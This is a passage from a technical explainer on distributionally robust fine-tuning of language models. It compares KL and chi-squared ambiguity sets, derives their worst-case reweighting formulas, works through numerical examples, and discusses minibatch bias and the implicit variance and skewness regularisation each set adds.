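# Chi-squared and KL ambiguity sets in the robust fine-tuning of language models

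## What is an ambiguity set, and why use one in fine-tuning?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a model when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, while DRO minimises the largest average loss under any distribution in a chosen collection. This collection is called the ambiguity set, or sometimes the uncertainty set, and it often consists of every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. Two common measures of that distance are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence.

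*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Ambiguity sets built around a data sample came in the 2010s. Researchers have since applied them to fine-tuning large language models, because a model tuned on one fixed collection of human judgements may meet users who write or judge differently.

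### Fine-tuning on demonstrations and on preferences

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has learned to continue text from a large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and the loss on each example is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the response. A good answer is often easier to recognise than to write, so a later stage usually uses comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

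Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those comparisons into a numerical reward. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard account. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y to a prompt x has an unknown reward r(x, y), and the annotator's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

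P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Write y_w for the response the annotator preferred and y_l for the one the annotator rejected. Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to adjust the language model π_θ so that it maximises

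E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For any reward r, the objective above has an exact solution, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from the difference of two rewards, and that difference is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

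L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ].

The margin is the quantity inside σ. At the start of training, the tuned model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss is 0.13 for a pair on which the model agrees with the label by a margin of 2, and 2.13 if it disagrees by the same margin.

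### From the average loss to the worst case

Let z stand for one training example (in DPO, a prompt, two responses and a label) and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and DRO then differ in one place:

ERM: minimise over θ the average (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

DRO: minimise over θ the maximum, over all Q in the ambiguity set, of E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)].

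The set is centred on the nominal distribution P, which in practice is the training sample or a minibatch, with equal probability on each example. If the set contains only P, the two objectives are the same. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe the DRO objective as a game in which an optimiser chooses the model and an adversary then chooses the worst distribution in the set. Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between two older methods. One treats the sample as the true distribution, which risks overfitting. The other guards against the single worst data point without using probabilities, which tends to produce very cautious decisions.

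Suppose a preference dataset holds 900 pairs with English prompts and 100 with Spanish ones. One model has an average loss of 0.2 on the English pairs and 1.2 on the Spanish pairs, and a second has 0.3 and 0.6. ERM picks the first model because its overall average loss is lower, 0.30 against 0.33. But if half of the eventual users write in Spanish, the first model's loss rises to 0.70 and the second's only to 0.45. With an ambiguity set that runs from the training mix to an even split, DRO would pick the second model. If the users resembled the training data, that model's average loss would be 0.03 higher than the first's.

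Xu and colleagues make the same argument about preferences. If most annotators in the training data favour one style of answer, standard DPO trains the model towards that style, leaving it badly aligned for a population with the opposite taste. Developers don't need to know in advance which population that will be, but they must choose the radius of the ambiguity set, which is how far from the training data that population might lie.

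### The KL and chi-squared balls

Both sets start from the ratio dQ/dP, which is the probability that Q gives to an example divided by the probability that P gives to it. On a sample of n examples this is simply a weight: an example with weight 3 counts three times as much as it did in ordinary training, and the weights average one. An f-divergence measures how far the weights stray from one. It takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the nominal distribution, D(Q, P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)]. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. An ambiguity set of radius ρ is then one of these two "balls":

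KL ball: all Q with E_Q[log(dQ/dP)] ≤ ρ.

Chi-squared ball: all Q with E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ ρ.

In the example above, moving the Spanish share from 10% to 15% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.028 and a KL divergence of 0.012. For small changes like this one, the KL divergence is roughly half the chi-squared divergence, so a fair comparison uses matched radii, with the KL ball's radius set to half the chi-squared ball's. This correspondence fails for large changes. Moving to an even split multiplies the weight of each Spanish pair by five, and the divergences become 1.78 and 0.51, because the square grows much faster than the logarithm as a weight increases.

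Some papers define the chi-squared divergence as ½E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²], which makes it agree with KL for small changes. A radius of 0.05 under this halved definition is a radius of 0.1 under the definition used here. Kuhn and colleagues' table of divergences shows that the Cressie–Read family, a standard way of writing many divergences with one formula, produces the halved version. Their own definition has no ½, and neither does the one in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026).

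Matching the radii also matters when interpreting experiments. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, compared both sets on language models with a chi-squared radius of 0.1 and a KL radius of 0.01. The matched KL radius would have been 0.05. Their KL set was therefore a good deal smaller, so any difference between the two methods reflects both the choice of divergence and the size of the set.

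The order of the two distributions also matters, since neither divergence is symmetric. Putting the nominal distribution first gives different sets. Kuhn and colleagues call the KL version the likelihood set and the chi-squared version the Neyman set, and they use "Pearson" for the chi-squared set above. Other references swap the names Pearson and Neyman, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

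### Three things called generalisation

Papers on robust fine-tuning promise better generalisation, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The oldest meaning, from sample to population, is whether a model that does well on its training pairs will also do well on new pairs from the same source. Theory can suggest a radius here. If the data can take only k distinct values, *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) gives a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability when the sample size n is large. The radius is f″(1)/(2n) times the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. (This distribution is distinct from the chi-squared divergence.) For 1,000 examples in ten categories, the radius is about 0.017 for the chi-squared ball and 0.0085 for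 the KL ball. The ratio is two to one, as before, because f″(1) is 2 for chi-squared and 1 for KL.

This recipe does not transfer directly to text, because prompts do not fall into ten categories and long ones rarely repeat. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) notes that a divergence ball around a sample may never include the true distribution, for instance when that distribution is continuous, but that the worst-case loss over the ball can still bound the population loss with high confidence.

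Generalisation under shift is a different problem, because the prompts or preferences at deployment come from a different distribution than the training data. More data from the original distribution does not help, so there is no reason for the radius to shrink as n grows. Xu and colleagues test for preference shift by fine-tuning Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by a reward model, then scoring them on different reward objectives. Jin and colleagues test for several prompt shifts, including familiar grade-school arithmetic problems translated into Spanish or given with an added phrase that triggers step-by-step reasoning.

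The remaining sense is generalisation from noisy labels or rewards to true quality. The users and prompts may be exactly those of the training data, but the training labels contain errors. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, create this situation by treating a strong reward model's preference probabilities as the truth and training on a version in which each preference flips with probability α. With α at 0.2, a true preference of 90% appears in the training data as 74%. They then test whether the tuned model satisfies the true preferences.

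Overoptimisation belongs under this last heading. It is the loss of true quality as a model keeps improving on an inaccurate reward or preference signal, and it can happen on the very prompts the model trained on. Sahu and Wells use the word as another name for distribution shift, but the two problems may need different remedies. A high loss on a training pair can mean that the pair represents users whom the model serves badly, or that the annotator clicked the wrong button. A method that gives high-loss pairs more weight cannot distinguish these cases from the loss alone.

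### Why a reweighting cannot contain a new prompt

Both divergences are infinite if Q gives any probability to something that has zero probability under P. A KL or chi-squared ball around a training sample therefore contains only reweightings of the examples in that sample. Kuhn and colleagues state this for discrete nominal distributions in general, and Chen and Paschalidis conclude that the restriction could hurt generalisation.

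Increasing the radius does not remove this limit. The most extreme reweighting puts all the probability on one of n examples, which gives a KL divergence of log n and a chi-squared divergence of n − 1, or about 6.9 and 999 for 1,000 examples. A ball of that radius already contains every possible reweighting, so enlarging it adds nothing. If the dataset in the earlier example had contained no Spanish pairs, no ambiguity set of either kind would have included a Spanish-speaking user. Nor can either kind include a familiar question in a wording that is absent from the dataset.

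Theorems often center the ball on the population that generated the data, which may include prompts missing from the sample. Xu and colleagues first define their robust losses this way, then substitute the sample for the population. Only the sample version can be computed, and its ball contains no distribution that gives weight to the missing prompts.

Robust fine-tuning may still help on unseen prompts. A network uses the same parameters for every input, so a model that has learned to cope with the harder part of its training data may also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. But this is a hope about how networks generalise, and the worst-case guarantee does not cover it. The gains that Jin and colleagues report on reworded or translated problems are therefore experimental results that the guarantee does not explain.

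A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that put probability on examples outside the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total cost of moving probability to turn one into the other, given some cost for moving an example z to a different example z′. The ball includes distributions over slightly altered training examples, which *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) names as its main advantage over f-divergence balls. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a KL ball around a discrete sample of real-valued data, by contrast, contains no continuous distribution.

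This freedom requires choosing a cost function. Distance is a natural candidate for numbers, but for text it is far from obvious how to measure the distance between two prompts so that it is small for a harmless rewording and large for a change of meaning. KL and chi-squared balls need no such choice because they work from the losses that training already computes, which is probably a large part of their appeal at the scale of a language model.

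### What the ball can go around

A preference example has several parts, and the ambiguity set doesn't have to cover all of them. Xu and colleagues put KL and Wasserstein balls around the joint distribution of the prompt, the two responses and the label. These balls allow the mix of prompts to change along with the mix of preferences, so they cover the English and Spanish example directly.

Kim and colleagues object that a joint ball allows the worst case to concentrate on highly unlikely prompts or responses, which makes training too cautious. They argue that developers control the process that produces prompts and responses, whereas human preference stays noisy however much data one collects. So they hold each prompt and its responses fixed and put a chi-squared ball around only the label. If q is the estimated probability that annotators prefer y₁, the ball contains every probability p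 with (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The objection is weaker against a reweighting ball than against a Wasserstein ball, because reweighting can only emphasize prompts already in the dataset, though it can still put heavy weight on a few odd ones. The label-only set does not directly protect against a change in the prompts, so the better choice depends on what the developer expects to go wrong.

The label-only ball also gives the simplest example of the support limit. With ρ = 0.1, an even split of opinion (q = 0.5) can move to about 0.66 in the worst case, and q = 0.9 can move to about 0.99 or down to about 0.81. A hard label (q = 1) cannot move, because the other answer has no probability under the nominal distribution. Kim and colleagues' method then reduces exactly to ordinary DPO, so it needs graded labels, from several annotators or from a model acting as judge, or hard labels that have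 been artificially softened.

*TPO* (2026) instead uses a Wasserstein ball on the label, where flipping the label counts as a distance of one. The ball can include distributions that give "no" some probability even when the observed label is a definite "yes". The method also protects separately against changes in the distribution of prompts and in the weights of groups in the data.

Jin and colleagues define the ambiguity set over segments of responses. Their method, which builds on PPO, splits each response in a minibatch into up to eight segments, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.05. Every response receives the same total probability, split equally among its segments, and the KL or chi-squared ball is centered on that distribution. In a batch of ten responses, for example, each segment of a four-segment response starts with a probability of 1/40. The worst-case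 distribution can then put more weight on one difficult step in a solution without putting more weight on the whole solution. The nominal distribution here consists of text that the model has just produced, and it changes at every update.

### A divergence on the data and a divergence on the model

The KL divergence has two roles here. In an ambiguity set, it compares two distributions over training data, and the ratio inside it is the weight on an example. In the RLHF objective, it compares the tuned model with the reference model, and the ratio inside it, π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), is how much more or less likely tuning has made a response. Increasing ρ therefore makes the worst case harsher, while increasing β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

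Many methods use both an ambiguity set on the data and a penalty on the model. The chi-squared version of Jin and colleagues' method, for example, uses a chi-squared ball on the data and a KL penalty on the model in the same training run. The two are easy to confuse in the literature because a method called χPO puts a chi-squared penalty on the model to guard against overoptimisation, and surveys of related work list it beside methods that put an ambiguity set on the data. As the ambiguity set's radius ρ falls to zero, Xu and colleagues' KL-robust loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss, which still has a KL penalty towards the reference model, through β.

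## How do the KL and chi-squared sets reweight the training data?

With the model held fixed, the worst distribution in either ball weights the examples in a batch so that their weighted average loss is as large as the radius allows. There are n weights, one per example, but they can be found by solving for a single number. This is because each problem has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value and only one unknown, whose solution also gives a formula for the weights.

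Write w = dQ/dP for the weight on an example, so that E_P[w] = 1 and the expected loss under Q is E_P[wℓ].

### Exponential weights from the KL ball

Start with a guess at the worst case. For some number η > 0, let Q_η be the distribution with weights

w = exp(ηℓ) / E_P[exp(ηℓ)].

The KL divergence of any other distribution Q from this guess is

KL(Q ‖ Q_η) = KL(Q ‖ P) − η·E_Q[ℓ] + log E_P[exp(ηℓ)],

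which follows from taking the logarithm of the weights and averaging over Q. Rearranging gives the expected loss under Q:

E_Q[ℓ] = (1/η)·log E_P[exp(ηℓ)] + KL(Q ‖ P)/η − KL(Q ‖ Q_η)/η.

Inside the ball, the middle term is at most ρ/η. The last term can only lower the total, since a KL divergence is never negative. So every Q in the ball satisfies

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (1/η)·log E_P[exp(ηℓ)] + ρ/η, for every η > 0.

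The two sides are equal when Q is Q_η itself and its divergence from P is exactly ρ. Some η nearly always achieves this. When η is close to zero, the weights are all close to one and the divergence is close to zero. As η grows, the divergence rises steadily towards log(1/p), where p is the share of examples tied for the highest loss. For any radius below that limit, then,

worst-case loss over the KL ball = inf over η > 0 of { (1/η)·log E_P[exp(ηℓ)] + ρ/η }.

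At larger radii the formula still holds, but η tends to infinity and all the weight goes to the hardest examples. Jin and colleagues prove the same formula in a more standard way, by attaching a multiplier ν to the constraint and setting η = 1/ν. Many papers use 1/η and call it a temperature. As the temperature falls, the weights go from nearly equal to concentrated on the examples with the highest losses.

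Under the KL set, the ratio of the weights on two examples is exp(η × the difference in their losses). Weights therefore grow exponentially with the loss, and no example gets zero weight while η is finite.

### Linear weights from the chi-squared ball

Because the weights average one, E_P[(w − 1)²] equals E_P[w²] − 1, and the chi-squared constraint is the same as E_P[w²] ≤ 1 + ρ. Now take any number c. Writing (x)₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise,

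E_P[wℓ] = c + E_P[w(ℓ − c)] ≤ c + E_P[w(ℓ − c)₊].

The inequality holds because the weights are not negative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares, so

E_P[wℓ] ≤ c + √(1 + ρ)·√E_P[(ℓ − c)₊²].

Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the weights are proportional to (ℓ − c)₊, which means

w = (ℓ − c)₊ / E_P[(ℓ − c)₊].

It remains to pick c so that these weights use up the whole radius, E_P[w²] = 1 + ρ. Such a c exists whenever ρ is below 1/p − 1, with p again the share of the hardest examples. This gives

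worst-case loss over the chi-squared ball = inf over c of { c + √(1 + ρ)·√E_P[(ℓ − c)₊²] }.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) has √(1 + 2ρ) here because it defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½. It also uses η for c, which is easy to confuse with the η in the KL formula. The KL η controls how strongly the weights respond to the loss. In the chi-squared formula, c is a loss cutoff. Examples with loss at or below c get no weight, and above c the weight increases linearly with the loss.

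If c lies below every loss in the batch, nothing is cut off and the weights simplify to

w = 1 + √ρ·(ℓ − m)/s,

where m is the mean loss and s its standard deviation. The worst-case loss is then m + √ρ·s, which is where the link between chi-squared sets and variance comes from. Jin and colleagues train on this closed form directly and skip the search for c. The formula is exact only if all the weights it gives are nonnegative, so no loss may be more than s/√ρ below the mean. At their radius of 0.1 that is about 3.2 standard deviations, and few batches will contain such an easy segment. At a large radius, though, the closed form can give the easiest examples negative weights, and a gradient step would then try to increase the loss on them.

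### A batch of five losses

Five examples with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0 illustrate the reweighting. Their mean loss is 1.0, and each starts with 20% of the weight. The table gives each example's share of the weight in the worst case, at two chi-squared radii and the matched KL radii.

| Loss | Ordinary training | Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | KL, ρ = 0.5 | Chi-squared, ρ = 2 | KL, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
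| 0.2 | 20% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16.1% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 5.1% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 85.5% |
| Average loss under these weights | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.16 | 2.44 | 2.65 |

For the chi-squared ball of radius 1, the cutoff c is about −0.02, so the weights are proportional to 0.22, 0.42, 0.62, 0.82 and 3.02, and the hardest example gets 59% of the total weight. For the KL ball of radius 0.5, η is about 0.82, so the weights are proportional to 1.18, 1.39, 1.64, 1.93 and 11.86, and the hardest example gets 66%.

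KL puts more weight than chi-squared on the hardest example, but it also weights the four easy ones more evenly. The example with loss 0.8 gets 1.6 times the weight of the example with loss 0.2 under KL, and 3.7 times under chi-squared. KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, and an exponential is fairly flat over a short range. Chi-squared weights follow a straight line that starts near zero, so they are almost proportional to the loss.

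The cutoff rises as the chi-squared radius grows. It reaches the lowest loss at a radius of 1.625. At radius 2 it is about 0.31, so the example with loss 0.2 contributes nothing to the update. The matched KL ball gives that example 2.4% of the weight.

The radius limits how much weight one enormous loss can take in a batch under KL, as it does under chi-squared. If the hardest loss were 300 instead of 3, its share would rise only to 60% in the chi-squared ball of radius 1 and 66% in the KL ball of radius 0.5. The exponential in the KL weights describes their relative sizes within a batch, but the radius still caps the total shift.

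### What each ball can contain

Suppose all the weight is spread evenly over a subgroup that makes up a share p of the data. Each example in the subgroup then has weight 1/p, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) and a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. For the Spanish pairs in the earlier example, which make up 10% of the dataset, these are 2.30 and 9. A KL radius of 2.30 matches a chi-squared radius of only 4.6, so if both radii grow in this ratio, the KL ball contains the all-Spanish distribution well before the chi-squared ball does.

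For large subgroups, the order reverses. Moving all the weight to half of the data takes a chi-squared radius of 1, which matches a KL radius of 0.5, but the KL ball needs a radius of 0.69. For a subgroup of about 28% of the data, the two balls need matched radii. So at matched radii neither ball contains the other, and which one gives the higher worst-case loss depends on the losses. In the batch of five, where one example is much harder than the rest, KL gives the higher worst-case loss. If half the examples have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0, the chi-squared ball of radius 1 gives a worst-case loss of 1, and the KL ball of radius 0.5 gives about 0.95.

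If the ball contains the training distribution restricted to a subgroup, the model's average loss on that subgroup cannot exceed the robust loss, even if the developer never specifies the subgroup. For a subgroup that makes up a fraction p of the data and a ball of radius ρ, this requires p ≥ 1/(1 + ρ) for chi-squared and p ≥ exp(−ρ) for KL. At a chi-squared radius of 0.1 and its matched KL radius of 0.05, the guarantee covers only subgroups that make up at least 91% of the data for chi-squared and 95% for KL, and most subgroups of concern are much smaller.

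At such radii, a small group gets partial protection. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ can raise a group's share of the weight from p to at most p + √(ρp(1 − p)), as long as that is at most one. With a radius of 0.1, the Spanish pairs can go from 10% to 19.5%. The matched KL ball allows 20.7%, and the smaller KL radius of 0.01 that Jin and colleagues used allows 14.5%.

The gap between the two sets widens as the group shrinks. If an example has a weight of 0.001, for example as one pair in a dataset of a thousand, its weight can rise to about 0.011 (11 times the original) at a chi-squared radius of 0.1 and about 0.023 (23 times) at a KL radius of 0.05. This difference matters equally whether the pair is rare and valuable or a mistake.

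One inclusion does hold at every radius, with a short proof. The KL divergence is the average of log w under Q. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at most the logarithm of the average weight:

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log w] ≤ log E_Q[w] = log E_P[w²] = log(1 + chi-squared divergence).

A chi-squared ball of radius ρ therefore always fits inside a KL ball of radius log(1 + ρ). The bound is exact when every example has either weight zero or the same positive weight, as in the subgroup calculation, so no smaller KL radius would work in general. The rule that KL is half of chi-squared for small changes requires every individual weight to be close to one. Dropping one example in eleven and spreading its weight evenly over the rest gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 but a KL divergence of 0.095 rather than 0.05, because the dropped example has weight zero.

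A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small chi-squared divergence. Raising an example's share of the data from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. A chi-squared constraint therefore limits very large weights in a way that a KL constraint does not. The difference is smaller in a small batch, because the chi-squared divergence cannot exceed n − 1 for a batch of n examples.

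The same arithmetic applies to the unmatched radii in Jin and colleagues, who train on batches of 256 responses. If each response counts as one segment, their chi-squared radius of 0.1 allows a single response up to about 6 times its original weight, and their KL radius of 0.01 allows up to about 4 times. Their KL set therefore allowed less reweighting of a single response than their chi-squared set, but at the matched radius of 0.05 it would have allowed more, about 9 times the original weight.

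### Solving for the weights in every batch

Turning these formulas into a training method takes little extra machinery. For each batch, the program

1. computes the loss on every example;
2. searches for the one unknown, either the η at which KL(Q_η ‖ P) equals ρ or the c at which E_P[w²] equals 1 + ρ;
3. calculates the weights from it;
4. takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss, holding the weights constant.

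Levy and colleagues state the standard result that the average of the individual gradients, weighted by the worst-case weights, is a gradient of the robust loss, so holding the weights constant in the last step is exact. The weights already maximise the expected loss, so a tiny change in them has no first-order effect on it.

The search takes little computation because both conditions move in one direction as the unknown changes. Levy and colleagues use bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer. Each step needs only the list of losses, so the computation it takes does not depend on the size of the model. In the mathematics experiment of Jin and colleagues, training took 10 hours with the method they built on, 11 hours 36 minutes with the chi-squared version and 11 hours 41 minutes with the KL version. They solve for η once per batch, over all 256 responses, rather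 than separately in the smaller slices that the hardware processes at one time. Solving within a slice of four responses would limit the worst-case reweighting to those four.

Sahu and Wells describe the chi-squared search for their alignment loss, which is the squared error in predicting the difference in reward between two responses. They sort the losses in the batch and then run a binary search for the cutoff c. However, the dual they print has √(2ρ) where their definition of the divergence requires √(1 + ρ). A different convention would not explain this, because with √(2ρ) and a radius ρ below ½, the expression keeps falling as c goes to minus infinity and so has no minimum. It looks like the halved-convention coefficient √(1 + 2ρ) with the 1 missing, and anyone who implements the method from the paper should restore the 1.

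### A fixed temperature in place of a radius

Several KL methods skip the search. In the KL version of their robust DPO, Xu and colleagues give each example in the batch a weight proportional to exp((ℓ − m)/τ), where m is the mean loss and τ is a temperature that the developer sets in advance. (Subtracting m has no effect, since it cancels when the weights are normalised.) Sahu and Wells do the same in their KL algorithm. These are exactly the weights of a KL ball with η = 1/τ, but with τ fixed, the radius of that ball depends on the losses.

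The algorithm still minimises a well-defined objective. The identity used to derive the KL dual shows that τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] is the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q ‖ P) over all distributions Q. A fixed temperature thus replaces the hard limit on the divergence with a penalty, and it does not keep the ambiguity set at a constant size during training.

When the weights are close to one, the implied radius is about Var(ℓ)/(2τ²), so it changes with the square of the spread of the losses. In the batch of five, a temperature of 1.21 corresponds to a radius of 0.5 and gives the hardest example 66% of the weight. If training halves every loss, the same temperature corresponds to a radius of 0.12, and the hardest example gets 41%. If the losses double instead, the radius is 1.28 and the share is 94%. With a fixed radius, multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the weights unchanged because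 η adjusts to compensate.

In DPO, every pair starts with the same loss, so the weights are equal and the implied radius is zero at any temperature. The radius begins to drift with the first training step, as the losses spread out. Xu and colleagues report results on a public set of language-model benchmarks for temperatures τ between 0.005 and 0.1. If the losses enter the formula unscaled, then at τ = 0.005 a gap of 0.01 between two losses makes one weight 7.4 times the other, and a gap of 0.05 makes it about 22,000 times. DPO losses can easily differ by more than that. In such a batch, nearly all the weight would go to the hardest pair, and the implied radius would be close to log n, the largest possible. The same paper also proves a theorem about how much data robust DPO needs, but the theorem assumes a ball of fixed radius ρ, so it does not describe a training run at fixed τ.

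An extreme loss also has a different effect when the temperature is fixed than when the radius is fixed. In the batch of five, raising the hardest example's loss from 3 to 6 at a fixed temperature of 1.21 increases its share of the weight from 66% to 96%. With the radius fixed at 0.5, its share cannot exceed 66%, however large the loss.

A fixed radius also has drawbacks. Early in DPO training, when the losses barely differ, it reweights the pairs as strongly as it will later on, even though the differences may mean very little. A fixed temperature leaves the weights nearly equal until the losses separate. In practice, nobody knows the right radius either. Levy and colleagues make this point about the chi-squared radius, and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty λ and tuning that directly on validation data. But with a fixed chi-squared penalty, the implied radius still changes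 with the scale of the losses, much as it does with a fixed temperature. Halving the losses divides the implied radius by exactly four, as long as no weight is cut to zero.

A fixed temperature makes experiments hard to compare, because two runs with the same τ but different loss functions, or at different stages of training, have ambiguity sets of different sizes. A paper could report the KL divergence of the weights over the course of training, which takes very little compute and would show which radius the method used.

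### Why small batches understate the worst case

A developer usually intends the ambiguity set to be a ball around the whole dataset, or around the population it was drawn from, but the algorithm solves for the worst case inside each batch. In ordinary training, using batches is harmless because the average loss over a random batch equals the average over the dataset in expectation. But Levy and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of a random batch is, on average, never higher than that of the distribution it came from, and usually lower.

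Suppose the loss is 1 on every Spanish pair and 0 on every English pair, and Spanish pairs again make up 10% of the data. Over the full dataset, a chi-squared ball of radius 1 can raise the Spanish share to 40%, so the robust loss is 0.40. If we instead draw random batches of ten, about 35% of them contain no Spanish pair, and their robust loss is zero at any radius. Batches with two or more Spanish pairs have a robust loss above 0.40, but the average over all batches is still only 0.33. With batches of 100, this average rises to about 0.396. The matched KL ball gives a robust loss of 0.50 on the full dataset and an average of 0.38 over batches of ten.

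The bias runs in this direction because each batch has its own worst-case distribution, and averaging these over all batches gives a distribution that lies in the ball around the population. The expected loss under this average therefore cannot exceed the population's worst case.

How fast the bias shrinks depends on the set. If the losses span a range of B, Levy and colleagues bound the bias for a chi-squared ball by a constant times B·√((1 + ρ)·log(n)/n), where n is the batch size. For a fixed chi-squared penalty, the bound is of order B²/(λn), which falls faster. They cover the KL ball only through their general result. That bound also falls as 1/n, but it requires the losses to have no sudden jumps when sorted from easiest to hardest, and the losses in the two-language example do have such a jump.

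A penalty can also make the gradient less noisy than a fixed radius does. Levy and colleagues show that with a chi-squared penalty, the variance of the batch gradient falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size. For a chi-squared ball of fixed radius, they construct cases in which the variance does not shrink, however large the batch. This advantage of fixed-penalty methods has to be weighed against the drift in their radius.

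In their experiments the bias mattered less than the worst-case bounds suggest. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. Very small batches settled at a worse robust loss, but nearly every batch size above 10 came close to the optimum, except with the chi-squared ball on the digits. Computing the worst case over the full dataset took 27 to 36 times as much work as using batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. The measured bias in the robust loss itself was about as large as their theory predicted, but the models that minimised the biased and unbiased losses were more alike than they had expected.

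They also tested multilevel Monte Carlo, which removes most of the bias. It uses mostly small batches and an occasional large one, combined so that the expected gradient is that of a much larger batch. Its gradients were so much noisier that ordinary batches of a well-chosen size worked better in practice.

The bias bounds do not depend on the form of the model, so they can apply to language models as well as linear classifiers. They require the losses to lie in a limited range, and they are most reassuring when the weights are spread over many examples. A very low fixed temperature can instead put almost all the weight on the hardest pair in the batch. The batch size then also controls how robust the training is, because the hardest of 512 pairs is usually much harder than the hardest of 8.

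## What kind of regularisation does each set add?

A regulariser is a term added to the average loss so that training favours some models over others that fit the data about equally well. An ambiguity set adds one implicitly, because the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus an excess that depends on how the losses vary across examples. For a small chi-squared ball, the excess is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. A small KL ball gives nearly the same excess, plus a term that grows when a few losses are much higher than the rest.

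### The chi-squared set penalises the standard deviation

The worst-case loss over a small chi-squared ball is m + √ρ·s, where m and s are again the mean and standard deviation of the losses. It cannot be higher at any radius, because the weights w average one and therefore

E_P[wℓ] = m + E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − m)] ≤ m + √(E_P[(w − 1)²])·s ≤ m + √ρ·s.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second follows from the limit on the divergence. Both are equalities for the worst-case weights until the radius reaches (s/(m − lowest loss))², where the easiest example's weight falls to zero. At larger radii, the worst-case loss is lower than the formula's value.

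The batch of five losses from earlier (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0) has m = 1 and s = 1.02. At radius 2, just past the limit of 1.625, the formula gives 2.442, while the true worst case is 2.441. But the formula keeps growing with the radius, and at radius 9 it gives 4.06, although no reweighting can raise the average above the highest loss, 3.0.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) bound this gap in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. If the losses span a range M, the formula overstates the worst case by at most ρM. They use half the divergence used here and write the radius as ρ/n, so the ρ in this bound equals 2ρ/n in their notation.

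### The KL set adds a term for skewness

The KL worst case has no equally simple closed form, but it can be expanded for small radii. Let ψ(η) = log E_P[exp(ηℓ)]. Under the exponential weights of the KL set, the expected loss is the derivative ψ′(η), and the KL divergence from P is ηψ′(η) − ψ(η). For small η,

ψ(η) = mη + s²η²/2 + γs³η³/6 + …,

where γ is the skewness of the losses, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by s³. A long tail of high losses makes it positive. Substituting this expansion gives

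KL divergence = s²η²/2 + γs³η³/3 + …

expected loss = m + s²η + γs³η²/2 + …

Setting the divergence equal to ρ gives η = √(2ρ)/s − 2γρ/(3s) + …, and therefore

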